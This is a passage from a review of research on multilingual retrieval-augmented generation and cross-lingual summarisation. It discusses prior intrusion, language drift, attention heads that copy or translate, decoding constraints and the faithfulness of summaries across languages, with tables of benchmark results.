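| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 55.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The paper reports that the two versions of the training closed 58.0% and 59.0% of the gap, but these figures are percentage points. The average gap fell from 60.3 points to 2.3 and 1.3, so the training removed 96% and 98% of it. The "up to 61.5%" in the abstract is also a drop in percentage points, from 63.0 to 1.5 for Llama.

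This success depends on knowing in advance which account to prefer. Ki and colleagues knew because they had commissioned the false account. After the first version of the training, Llama gave the original fact in 87.0% of its answers to English questions, up from 15.7%. Training it on the false facts instead could also have closed the gap, because everyone would then have received the same wrong answer.

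The researchers swapped the two versions of each fact and repeated the experiment, and the gap again almost disappeared. If they retrained the models for this, the models could have learned to answer from whichever language contained the original facts in training. That would be little help to a service whose English pages are sometimes out of date. And if the harbour office already knows which notice is wrong, it can take that notice down.

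Another approach is to translate all the passages into the question's language, so that the model can't choose between them by language. Park and Lee did this, then had a model rewrite each translated passage using information from its training. Aya Expanse 8B scored 49.7 on Korean questions when given only the translations, and 55.0 when also given the rewritten passages.

For a grounded answer, the rewriting step is a bad idea even though it improves the score. If the rewriting model learned in training that the ferry leaves at 08:00, it can add this time to a passage that the answering model uses as evidence. Prior intrusion would then occur before the answering model starts, and a check against the rewritten passage would support the wrong time. Translation alone avoids this step, but it can introduce its own errors and doesn't show which notice is right.

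### Asking for the disagreement

A service can also instruct the model to report conflicts. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *X-MADAM-RAG*, gave Qwen2.5 7B short Chinese and English texts and asked it for an answer, its sources and a note of any conflict. The model explicitly stated the disagreement in 74% of cases where the texts conflicted. On a smaller set with more natural wording, it did so in 62%.

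They also built a system that extracted an answer from each text separately and compared them. It reported every conflict in the original test, where the texts followed fixed templates, but only 58% when the wording was more natural. The comparison worked perfectly when the researchers supplied the right answer for each text, so the errors came from extracting the answers. Kang and colleagues tested only one small model on short texts, so these rates may not hold for stronger models or longer documents.

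Still, if a model of this size can often report a conflict when asked, the larger models' failure to mention conflicts in WALDO doesn't show that they overlooked the other article. They may have read both and given one answer because they were prompted for one. Rerunning WALDO with a prompt that lets models report both accounts would help distinguish these explanations. Clear labels may also help. For its two-source task, *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* put a header above each passage to reduce the risk that a model would ignore one.

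If the reply gives both departure times, 07:40 and 07:50, the Bengali-speaking passenger can arrive before 07:30, when boarding would close for the earlier departure, even if the model hasn't worked out which notice is right.

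## Carrying source facts into the answer language

Suppose the model has found the English ferry notice, read it correctly and trusted it over both its memory and the other notice. It could copy the relevant words into an English answer, but in a Bengali answer it has to replace all of them, except perhaps the digits of 07:40.

### Copying and translating

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can repeat a name by copying its tokens, even if the name is new to it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this in four open models. They found some heads that copy the next token and others, which they call concept heads, that pick up the meaning of a whole word.

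In one experiment, researchers disabled either the token-copying heads or the concept heads and had the models repeat or translate lists of ten words. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the token-copying heads ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation intact, while disabling the concept heads damaged translation but not copying. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change, because it could use either group of heads to do so. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. Three of the four models behaved this way, and the results for the fourth, Pythia, were less clear.

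An English answer from an English notice can therefore copy words directly or work from their meaning, while a Bengali answer has to work from meaning for nearly everything. This probably gives the model's memory more influence over the wording, but the experiment didn't test that because it used word lists rather than documents.

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, examined how the translating step fails. They gave two models 400 words in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu to translate into 36 languages. A tool called the logit lens let them see which word a model would have produced if it had stopped at an earlier layer. They counted a word as understood if any of these earlier words was a correct translation into any language. They then calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

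translation share = (words right at an earlier layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

If a model has 300 of 400 words right at some point but only 200 at the end, then 100 of its 200 final errors, or 50%, are words it had right earlier. This share was above 50% for 65% of the language pairs with Aya 23 8B and 78% with Llama 3.1 8B, and it was highest for low-resource target languages. When the source language was Telugu, Aya often failed earlier because it hadn't understood the word.

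The count is generous, since one correct word in any language at any of several layers is enough. Still, the results suggest that a model can represent the right idea internally but fail to produce the Bengali word for it.

### Names, numbers and small words

Translation research has documented errors with names for years. In *PORTULAN ExtraGLUE Datasets and Models* (2024), the translation service DeepL changed "Jane" and "Joan" in the same sentence to "Joana" in Portuguese. It also kept "John" in one sentence and changed it to "João" in the next, which made one man look like two. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) studied systems that translate speech, where some errors come from misrecognized audio. The most common errors with people's names were leaving the name out and replacing it with another, such as "Mr Muhammadi" for "Mr Allister".

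Transliteration, or spelling a name by its sound in another script, is harder still. *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018) points out that Hebrew and Arabic usually omit vowel marks, so a system converting a name into English has to guess the vowels. The systems in that study also couldn't learn that "Hillary" is a more common spelling than "Hilarry", so the paper suggests giving them information about how common each name is.

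That would help with most names, but it would get the name wrong for a woman who really spells hers Hilarry. Large language models learn in training which names are common, so they probably have both the advantage and the fault. None of these studies measured how often a familiar name replaces a rare one in a grounded answer.

An answer can correctly replace a name in the source with a more familiar form. "Cologne" is a translation of "Köln" because both names refer to the same city. The replacement is prior intrusion when the remembered form refers to something else. For instance, if a harbour has two boats called *Hilarry* and *Hillary*, an answer that writes *Hillary* for *Hilarry* sends passengers to the wrong boat.

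Digits should be safer, since many languages can copy them. But *Do Not Change Me* (2025) found that translation systems sometimes alter or drop items that should stay unchanged, including emojis, social media handles and codes made of letters and digits. In six of the systems, the most common error was dropping the item, and in four of those six, most of the dropped items were emojis. Google Translate was the most likely to get a single character wrong. A missing emoji usually does little harm, but one wrong character can make a booking code useless, and the reader has no way to notice the error.

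The remaining risks are arguments from how languages differ, not measured results:

- **Times and dates.** "Half seven" is 7:30 in British English, but the German phrase that matches it word for word, "halb sieben", is 6:30.
- **Units.** If a notice gives a new crossing as 12 nautical miles, an answer in kilometres should give about 22. A model that has learned 18 km for the old crossing could write that instead of doing the calculation. It would have had less opportunity to do so if it could have copied the "12".
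- **Technical terms.** DeepL translated one "pot" with two different Portuguese words, so a reader might think there were two objects. A model might similarly give a new type of ferry ticket the name of an older, better-known one.
- **Qualifications.** A German answer has to render "may leave" with either "kann" (it is possible) or "darf" (it is allowed). If most timetables in the training text simply state when and where a ferry leaves, the model may drop the "may" altogether.

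Researchers could test for this displacement with pairs of notices that differ in one detail, such as a common name in one and a similar but rare name in the other. If the common name replaces the rare one more often in Bengali answers than in English ones, and Bengali notices don't produce the same difference, the language mismatch is making the displacement worse.

### Heads that fetch a fact and translate it

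Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry a fact from one language to another. They hid a sentence, such as a recommendation to walk in a Beijing park and then have an espresso, in a long stretch of Wikipedia text and asked the model about it. To find ordinary retrieval heads, they kept the text, question and answer in one language. They credited a head each time the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence while the head was attending most strongly to that same token in the text.

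For what they call retrieval-transition heads, the text was in English and the question and answer were in another language, such as German. (To test answers in English, they used Chinese text.) Another language model matched each German token to the English token it translated, and a head earned credit for attending most strongly to the match:

score = output tokens for which the head attends most to the matching source token / tokens evaluated

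When a person checked the matching on 50 English–Chinese examples, only about two-thirds of the links were right. But using GPT-4.1 for the matching produced 23 of the same top 25 heads for Chinese, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model is used.

The retrieval-transition heads were mostly different from the retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5 7B, only two heads were in the top 15 of both kinds for German. The leading retrieval-transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, while the leading retrieval heads were mostly in the late layers. Feucht and colleagues found a similar arrangement, with concept heads in fairly early layers and many token-copying heads in late ones, but neither study shows that its heads are the same ones the other found.

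Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time, so that those heads contributed nothing, and averaged the scores over three to five languages. MGSM contains maths problems and MMLU-ProX contains exam questions, and both are scored by accuracy. MLQA and XQuAD test reading and are scored by word overlap.

| Model and test | Nothing masked | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
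|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XQuAD | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |

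Masking the retrieval-transition heads lowered scores the most in every row. But the text and the answer were in the same language in all these tests, so the scores don't measure what happens to a fact when a model reads it in English and answers in German. Llama's score on English maths problems fell from 73.2 to 3.6, although there was nothing to translate. Patel and colleagues think the model reasons in a form that is largely independent of language and needs these heads to put the result into words, even in English.

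The retrieval-transition heads may also simply be necessary for writing coherently. An LLM judge examined Qwen's German exam answers that became wrong both when these heads were masked and when the retrieval heads were masked. It found 64% of the answers incoherent in the first case and 13% in the second. For Llama on the two German reading tests, masking the retrieval-transition heads lowered scores less than masking the retrieval heads did (1.7 points against 5.0 on XQuAD, and 2.4 against 4.3 on MLQA).

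A more direct test would mask the heads while the model answers in German from an English document that contradicts its memory. If the model then wrote fluent German but gave the remembered fact instead of the document's, that would be good evidence that these heads help keep remembered facts out of the answer.

### One correct passage, two possible languages

Qi and colleagues tested the whole step from passage to answer by giving four models a passage that contained the right answer, either in the language of the question or in another. The tests covered 48 languages and used three datasets: XQuAD, which has parallel passages; MKQA, with 5,951 questions that people had asked a search engine; and Global-MMLU, with 4,136 exam questions. The prompts specified the answer language. They later repeated the XQuAD test on two more models, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5-nano.

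The table gives the percentage of XQuAD answers that contained the exact expected wording, averaged over the 12 question languages.

| Model | No passage | Passage in the question's language | Passage in another language | Right, but in the passage's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 10.6 | 67.1 | 31.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.3 | 69.2 | 36.5 | 9.6 |
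| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 70.8 | 37.7 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.3 | 56.5 | 40.4 | 6.4 |

The answers in the last column are not included in the column before it. Even when the two columns are added together, every model did much worse with a foreign-language passage.

Much of the remaining loss comes from the scoring. Qi and colleagues read 40 of Aya's Spanish and Chinese answers that were marked wrong when the passage was in a foreign language but right when it was in the answer language. Most were reasonable answers worded differently from the expected ones. In one case, the expected Spanish answer used "lengua" for "language" and Aya wrote "idioma", although it had copied the expected phrase when given a Spanish passage.

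GPT-4.1-nano also judged Aya's answers. Averaged over the 12 languages, it accepted 90.9% of answers based on same-language passages and 67.5% of those based on foreign-language passages. Another 19.5% of the foreign-passage answers were right but in the wrong language, which leaves a gap of about 4 points. Of the 35 points that Aya lost under exact matching, roughly 12 came from the exact matching itself, 20 from answers in the wrong language and 4 from everything else, including any misreading or prior intrusion. This division is rough because it relies on one small judge.

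The same scoring problem can make a more multilingual model look less truthful than it is. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant foreign sentence to English factual questions. The resulting errors were concentrated in models that can write fluently in that language.

Not all the rejected wordings were harmless, though. One expected answer was the Chinese for "Aristotelian cosmology". With an English passage, Aya used the standard Chinese name for Aristotle. With an Arabic or Greek passage, it made up a phonetic spelling. Qi and colleagues count all three as correct translations, but a Chinese reader might not recognise the philosopher from the phonetic spellings. The standard name would have made those answers better, so a model needs to remember how Chinese writes "Aristotle" even when it should ignore everything else it remembers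 about him.

The language of the question predicted accuracy better than the language of the passage. For example, when the passage was in a different language from the question, Qwen2.5 averaged 63.1% accuracy on English questions and 20.9% on Greek ones. Qi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is writing the answer rather than understanding the passage. Exact-match scoring could also explain part of this pattern, since it is more likely to mark a correct answer wrong in a language where word endings change with the grammar.

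The paper's other datasets give qualified support to the conclusion. On MKQA, when correct answers in any language were counted, Aya scored 73.6% with same-language passages and 71.1% with foreign-language ones. On the exam questions, where the models only had to choose a letter, the passage's language made almost no difference. But the passages raised Aya's score by only about 8 points, from 46.6% to 55.0%, so a 10% smaller gain from foreign-language passages would have lowered its score by less than a point.

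Qi and colleagues also checked whether Aya was using the passages. They compared the probability of each answer token with and without the passage, and called an answer context-sensitive if at least one token's probability changed by more than a set amount. At the strictest setting, 95% of XQuAD answers from same-language passages and 98% from foreign-language passages were context-sensitive, as were all the MKQA answers. The passage therefore influenced nearly every answer, but this doesn't rule out prior intrusion, because a model can take a ship's name from the passage and its departure time from memory.

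They then added distracting passages, which were related to the question but lacked the expected answer. Across the four original models, average accuracy on MKQA was 64.8% with one correct foreign-language passage. It fell to 47.4% with three distractors in the question's language and to 49.1% with three in other languages. In the attribution analysis, distractors in the question's language also had slightly more influence on Aya. Three correct foreign-language passages gave better results than one correct passage in the question's language (77.7% against 73.6% for Aya), which is another reason to search in several languages.

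### When the answer slips into another language

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that a model that understands an Arabic question may still answer it in English because English tokens are so frequent in training that the model favors them as it writes. The researchers translated 3,000 questions and their documents into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, the instructions and four worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the documents.

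On Chinese questions from HotpotQA, one of the datasets, Llama 3 8B answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the documents were in Chinese and 68.4% when they were in English. When it didn't answer in the requested language, it usually answered in English, even if neither the question nor the documents were in English. This is good evidence that the model is biased towards English, though the study didn't measure how token frequency affects the switch.

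Models can drift toward the passage's language as well as toward English. In a test by Qi and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B received English questions with passages in other languages, and 39.1% of the time it gave the right answer in the passage's language, which looks like simple copying.

Written reasoning also seems to affect the language of the answer. Models often do better if they write out their steps before answering, and the worked examples encouraged this. For Chinese questions with English documents, adding the examples raised Llama's ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer, from 0.124 to 0.182. But the share of answers in Chinese fell from 88.3% to 68.4%. The reasoning reportedly often began in the right language and drifted into English partway through.

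Longer reasoning did not drift more, which suggests that drift doesn't simply build up as the model writes. With English documents, 68.5% of answers with under 50 tokens of reasoning were in Chinese, compared with 73.3% of those with over 200. The examples or the type of reasoning may matter more than the length of the reasoning.

The study's figures only partly support its conclusion that drift is a failure of writing, not understanding. When the researchers translated the drifted answers back into Chinese, the ROUGE score rose from 0.182 to 0.263, which recovered about half the loss relative to the 0.341 scored with Chinese documents. GPT-4o judged that 54.7% of the answers matched the expected one in meaning, but the study gives no same-language figure for comparison.

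The researchers also sorted drifted answers by type. Between 55% and 74% differed from the expected answer in how they wrote a name. Few, often less than 5%, were fluent but false because of associations from a dominant language such as English. These errors are the closest to prior intrusion. But the sample contained only answers in the wrong language, so it can't be used to estimate how common these errors are in the Bengali answers that a Bengali speaker would read and believe.

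### Soft constrained decoding

The study's remedy changes how the model chooses each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Soft constrained decoding adjusts the scores first:

- answer-language tokens: new score = 1.1 × old score
- digits, punctuation and shared symbols: no change
- tokens of other languages: new score = 0.9 × old score

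The adjustment starts after the first five tokens, because early output can be unstable. If an English token scores 20 and its Chinese equivalent 18, the English token is about seven times as likely (e²). The adjustment changes the scores to 18 and 19.8, which makes the Chinese token about six times as likely (e^1.8). An English token can still be more likely after the adjustment if its original score is far enough above the Chinese token's.

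The formula multiplies the scores of tokens it should discourage by 0.9, but this raises negative scores and makes those tokens more likely. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would avoid this. Sorting tokens by script works better for Chinese and English than for French and English, because French and English share an alphabet.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with Chinese questions from HotpotQA.

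| Documents and method | Answers in Chinese | ROUGE | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, instruction only | 68.4% | 0.182 | 104.0 |
| English, only Chinese tokens allowed | Not reported | 0.155 | 38.6 |
| English, stray answers translated afterwards | 100% | 0.263 | Not reported |
| English, soft constrained decoding | 90.6% | 0.306 | 134.9 |
| Chinese, instruction only | 92.0% | 0.341 | Not reported |

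Soft constrained decoding did better than banning other languages outright, which cut the reasoning short. It also did better than the instruction alone for Arabic and Russian answers and on the other two datasets. Translating afterwards was sometimes as good or better. With Qwen2.5 7B on the MuSiQue dataset, for instance, translation scored 0.357 for Chinese answers from English documents, against 0.349 for soft constrained decoding.

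### Does the right language preserve the facts?

ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The score rises when a model writes the same fact in Chinese instead of English, even if the rest of the answer disagrees with the documents. The study didn't check faithfulness, so its results can't show whether the constraint added or removed unsupported claims.

Penalising English tokens might add factual errors, because it doesn't teach the model a Bengali spelling it lacks. If the model can't write a boat's name in English letters, it has to use its next-best option, which could be a clumsy phonetic spelling, a vague phrase such as "the morning boat" or the name of a better-known boat. *TLPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models not to mix languages, argues that models often use English words to keep a meaning precise, and that penalising all of them could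 reduce accuracy. Its experiments therefore include one setting that treats English as neutral and a stricter one that treats it as an error.

Kochelka and colleagues found more encouraging results, at least for large models. The two largest models were highly faithful even in Upper Sorbian, although they scored only 3.53 out of 5 for fluency. The smallest models averaged 1.43 for faithfulness.

Their experiment also comes close to the two-by-two design for isolating the effect of a mismatch. The input data was in Czech or Slovak, and the models wrote in both languages. Average faithfulness was 4.77 when the input and output languages matched and 4.74 when they didn't, a difference of only 0.03 points. Some replies in the wrong language may account for part of that difference.

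But Czech and Slovak are among the easiest language pairs. They share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary, so a model can copy many names and terms unchanged. We would learn far more about the ferry passenger's case from the same comparison between English and Bengali.

An answer can include the original wording of anything that is hard to translate. If a Bengali reply gives a pier's name in Bengali and then "East Pier" in brackets, a passenger can match it to the sign at the harbour. A strict ban on English tokens would prevent the reply from including the English name, and even a soft penalty makes it less likely to appear.

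## Summaries written in a different language from the document

Suppose the harbour office publishes a twelve-page English report on the year's ferry changes, and a Bengali speaker asks a model for a summary. The model has to pick a dozen facts from hundreds, condense them and write them in Bengali, whereas a question about a departure time would require only one fact.

Small error rates add up across a summary, as they do in questions that combine several facts. If a model gets 98% of claims right in English and 96% in Bengali, a twelve-claim summary will be entirely right about 78% of the time in English and 61% in Bengali.

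Compression makes errors harder to define. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tells annotators to accept a summary sentence that leaves out details or uses a broader term, as long as it keeps the original meaning. By that rule, "before eight" can replace "07:40". Cutting the "may" from the sentence about the east pier also saves space, but it changes the meaning. The model could also add background to a summary from memory, such as a sentence on the ferry's history.

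Early studies found many errors. In *Evaluating Factuality in Cross-lingual Summarization*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied summaries written in a different language from the document. They found factual errors in over half of the machine-written summaries and over 27% of the reference summaries. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) reported more unsupported content in other languages than in English, but each of their summaries was in the same language as its document.

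### One article in 24 languages

*Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2024) introduced the task of summarising one document in several languages so that the summaries agree in meaning. Ryu and colleagues built MEA to test this task in 24 languages. They started from 200 CNN and Daily Mail articles with English summaries that experts had checked for key information, and used Google Translate to produce reference summaries in the other languages.

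Four open-weight models, with 2 to 20 billion parameters, then summarised the English articles in each language. An LLM judge scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article, which is the closest of the four to faithfulness. The table shows the consistency scores for summaries written directly in the answer language. The high-resource group has 15 languages and the mid-resource group has six, including Bengali. The low-resource group has only Burmese, Khmer and Georgian.

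| Model | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.42 | 3.65 | 3.09 | 1.26 | 2.63 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 4.46 | 4.25 | 4.12 | 3.25 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.80 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.61 | 4.33 | 4.06 | 3.28 | 4.14 |

Every model's average score was lower in the high-resource group than in English, and fell again in each lower-resource group. But scores for individual languages varied widely. Tiny-Aya-Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model trained fairly evenly across languages, scored 4.43 in Khmer, almost the same as in English, but 1.50 in Georgian. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.81 in Chinese, which makes up much of its training text, and 4.80 in English. Changing the language therefore doesn't always lower the score, and how much a model was trained in the answer language may matter more than how much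 text exists in that language.

One article about Scottish football mentions that the club Hibs will face Falkirk in the Scottish Cup semi-finals. A German summary got this right, but a Hungarian one put the match in the final, and a Turkish one put it in the semi-final of the "Champions Cup".

The Hungarian word for a semi-final is the word for a final with a prefix, so the model may have understood the article but left out the prefix. The Turkish error looks more like prior intrusion, since the model replaced the competition with one whose name sounds more familiar. It could also be a bad guess at how to translate "Scottish Cup", and the summary alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

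### Direct summaries and two-step routes

A service can have the model write the Bengali summary directly, summarise in English and translate the result, or translate the whole article into Bengali and summarise that. Ryu and colleagues compared all three methods. The next table shows how much each two-step method changed the consistency score relative to writing the summary directly. Each cell gives the changes for high-, mid- and low-resource languages, in that order.

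| Model | Summarise, then translate | Translate, then summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +0.06 / +0.19 / +0.29 | +0.14 / +0.20 / +0.41 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | −0.16 / −0.17 / −0.05 | −0.11 / −0.09 / −1.23 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.07 / −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.06 / −0.09 / −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.01 / 0.00 / +0.22 | −0.44 / −0.35 / −0.04 |

The smallest model did better with either two-step method than when it wrote the summary directly. The other models usually did as well or slightly better writing directly, except that gpt-oss-20b did better in low-resource languages when it summarised in English first.

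Translating the whole article first was the riskiest method. Ryu and colleagues suggest that errors in the translated article carry over into the summary. The 1,024-token cap on Tiny-Aya-Global's output may also have contributed to its large drop. A full news article in Burmese or Khmer can easily be longer than that, so the cap would cut off the translation and the summary would miss the end of the article.

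One article reported that a man had been accused of manipulating a Wikipedia profile, which he denied. The direct Korean summary described the manipulation as a suspicion, but the summary of the translated article presented it as fact, reporting that sanctions had been imposed because of it.

*DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, gives stronger support for summarising in English first. With English articles, this approach raised SEA-LION-v4-27B's chrF score by 4.4 points in low-resource languages and 1.0 in high-resource ones. chrF counts short runs of characters that a summary shares with a reference, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. The paper's explanation, that summarising and translating at once overloads the model, fits the results for Qwen3.5-2B better than those for Qwen3.5-9B.

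When the document is already in the reader's language, translating it into English to summarise it seems like a bad idea. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025), models translated Amharic articles into English, summarised them and translated the summaries back. The better of two models scored 15.29 for word overlap this way, while the best model that worked without this translation step scored 21.83.

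### Where the errors appear inside the model

Like Bafna and colleagues, Ryu and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which tokens the models favoured at earlier layers. For 12 languages with non-Latin scripts, they tracked when tokens in the answer language appeared and when the models began to favour tokens from the reference summary.

Words from the English reference summary were largely absent at every layer, though they should appear first if a model summarised in English internally and then translated. Answer-language tokens and summary content rose together near the end of the network, most sharply at layer 23 in Qwen3.5-2B, layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and layer 35 in Tiny-Aya-Global. Chinese was an exception in the Qwen models, where it appeared much earlier.

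To study errors, the researchers used software that recognises numbers, dates, times and units. They defined two kinds of error:

- invented items = items in the summary that are in neither the article nor the reference summary
- omitted items = items in the reference summary that are missing from the model's summary

They then measured how much probability the model gave to each item's tokens at each layer. Invented items became likely at about the same layers as the answer language did. The Qwen models gave invented items high probability, so a service couldn't catch these errors by looking for signs of uncertainty. The probability of omitted items stayed near zero at every layer, which suggests that the model didn't drop them at the last step.

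This doesn't show that the late layers cause the errors. Correct words also become visible late, and a fact could go wrong earlier in a form the logit lens doesn't turn into a recognisable word. For example, the retrieval-transition heads that Patel and colleagues found in other models were mainly in the middle layers. The software also ignores names, so it would have missed the Turkish "Champions Cup".

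### Steering with an English summary

These errors were much less common in English summaries, so Ryu and colleagues tried to make the model's internal state more like its state when summarising in English. The technique, called activation steering, changes the numbers passed between layers without retraining the model. They applied it to Qwen3.5-2B in four steps:

1. Have the model summarise the article in English, and record its internal states just before layer 23.
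2. Estimate the direction that separates English from the answer language, using the other articles.
3. Remove that direction from the English states and average what remains. This average is called the anchor.
4. While the model writes in the answer language, move its state a tenth of the way towards the anchor at each token.

The last step is:

new state = old state + 0.1 × (anchor − old state)

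The table shows consistency scores for the five languages reported in detail.

| Language | Direct | Steered | Summarise, then translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| Korean | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| Greek | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| Bengali | 2.63 | 2.61 | 3.13 |
| Georgian | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.74 |

The paper describes the improvement as consistent across languages, but consistency with the article fell slightly in Bengali and more in Georgian. Fluency improved more, rising from 3.12 to 3.96 in Korean and from 1.85 to 2.48 in Bengali. Steering therefore made the Bengali summaries easier to read but not more faithful.

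Steering also requires an English summary of the same article. Translating an English summary gave a higher consistency score in all five languages, so steering is more useful for studying the model than for running a service.

### What MEA can't separate

All of MEA's articles are in English, so the 0.54-point gap between Qwen3.5-9B's English and Bengali scores may reflect the model's general weakness in Bengali as well as any effect of the mismatch between article and summary language.

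The judge adds more uncertainty, because Zhou and colleagues found a bias between languages in LLM judges that is almost as large as this gap. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, found that the better a model is in a language generally, the better it grades in that language. Judges can also disagree widely. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found hallucinations in none of 1,000 Bengali summaries, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them in 25.5%.

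The machine-translated references are a smaller problem. For *Revisiting Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2023), two expert translators examined older data sets and found factual errors carried over from the original English summary in 7–46% of sampled items, and errors introduced by translation in 13–47%. MEA started from better English summaries, and GPT-4o-mini flagged major translation problems in at most 2.5% of items in any language. Any remaining errors mainly affect the word-overlap scores and the layer analysis, because the consistency score depends on the article.

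The age of the articles matters more for prior intrusion. They are over ten years old, so the models' training data may cover the same events, which could raise the scores. A test of prior intrusion would need altered versions of the articles, in both English and the answer language.

### Training that adds errors

In *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) had people look for factual errors instead of using a judge. The study covers news, encyclopedia articles, dialogues, how-to guides and technical texts in six languages: English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian. The researchers tested 18 models and also trained the open ones on 19,530 examples of documents with summaries.

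Evaluators then checked GPT-4's and two smaller models' summaries of 100 test documents, before and after this training. They looked for four kinds of error: events that the document doesn't support (hallucinations), wrong details, statements that contradict what happened, and wrong names for those involved. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error.

| Model | Hallucination | Wrong details | Contradiction | Wrong name |
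|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B, before training | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Llama 2 13B, after training | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B, before training | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B, after training | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Training raised Llama's word-overlap score from 21.5 to 37.7, well above GPT-4's 25.7, but its hallucination rate also rose from 17% to 23%. A service that chose between the two models by word overlap would therefore have picked the trained Llama, which had almost three times GPT-4's hallucination rate.

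Wang and colleagues suspect that the training summaries caused the increase in errors. People wrote these summaries and often included background that wasn't in the document, so the models may have learned to do the same. With only 100 summaries per model, a rise of five or six points could be chance, but hallucinations and wrong details increased in both models.

If this explanation is right, the training encourages unsupported additions, and any that come from memory are prior intrusion. This could happen even when the summary is in the same language as the document. About three-quarters of the study's examples pair a document with a summary in another language, and the published error rates combine these with the same-language examples. GPT-4's 8% therefore gives a rough idea of how often an older strong model hallucinated when most summaries were in a different language from the document,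 but it doesn't measure fidelity drift.

### Speeches in the European Parliament

The mismatch can also be reversed, with English summaries of sources in many languages. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006, when the Parliament still published official translations. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote two English summaries of each debate, one from the original multilingual transcript and one from the official English version.

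This design keeps the answer in English and changes only the language of the source. If models misrepresent Estonian speakers because they read Estonian poorly, giving them the official translation should fix the problem.

The researchers also had to check whether summaries credited opinions to the right speakers. In their example, three people discuss whether to spend money on doughnuts. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, a faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72, and a fair paraphrase scored only 0.62. So the researchers used another model, Qwen3, to extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the speaker's own speech. With this method, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. In a check of 30 speakers, human annotators judged 96% of the extractions accurate.

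Across the five models, speeches in lower-resource languages had lower scores. These speeches also scored lower when the models were given the official English translations, so poor comprehension of the original languages can't explain the gap in that case.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations had already lost information, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The measurement may also be responsible, because even English summaries made from the English version are scored against the original speech. If the scoring model represents Estonian poorly, an accurate English summary of an Estonian speech will get a low score. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and the small number of speeches in some languages.

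When someone spoke in the debate affected how well the summaries represented them more than the language they used. Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less well, and the two smallest, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, often left them out. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the problem but did not remove the language penalty.

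A new boarding rule on page six of the twelve-page ferry report may therefore be at greater risk because of its position than because the reader's language is Bengali. A test that compares documents in two languages should keep the facts in the same order. Otherwise, researchers could confuse the effects of position and language.

### A production study with almost no difference

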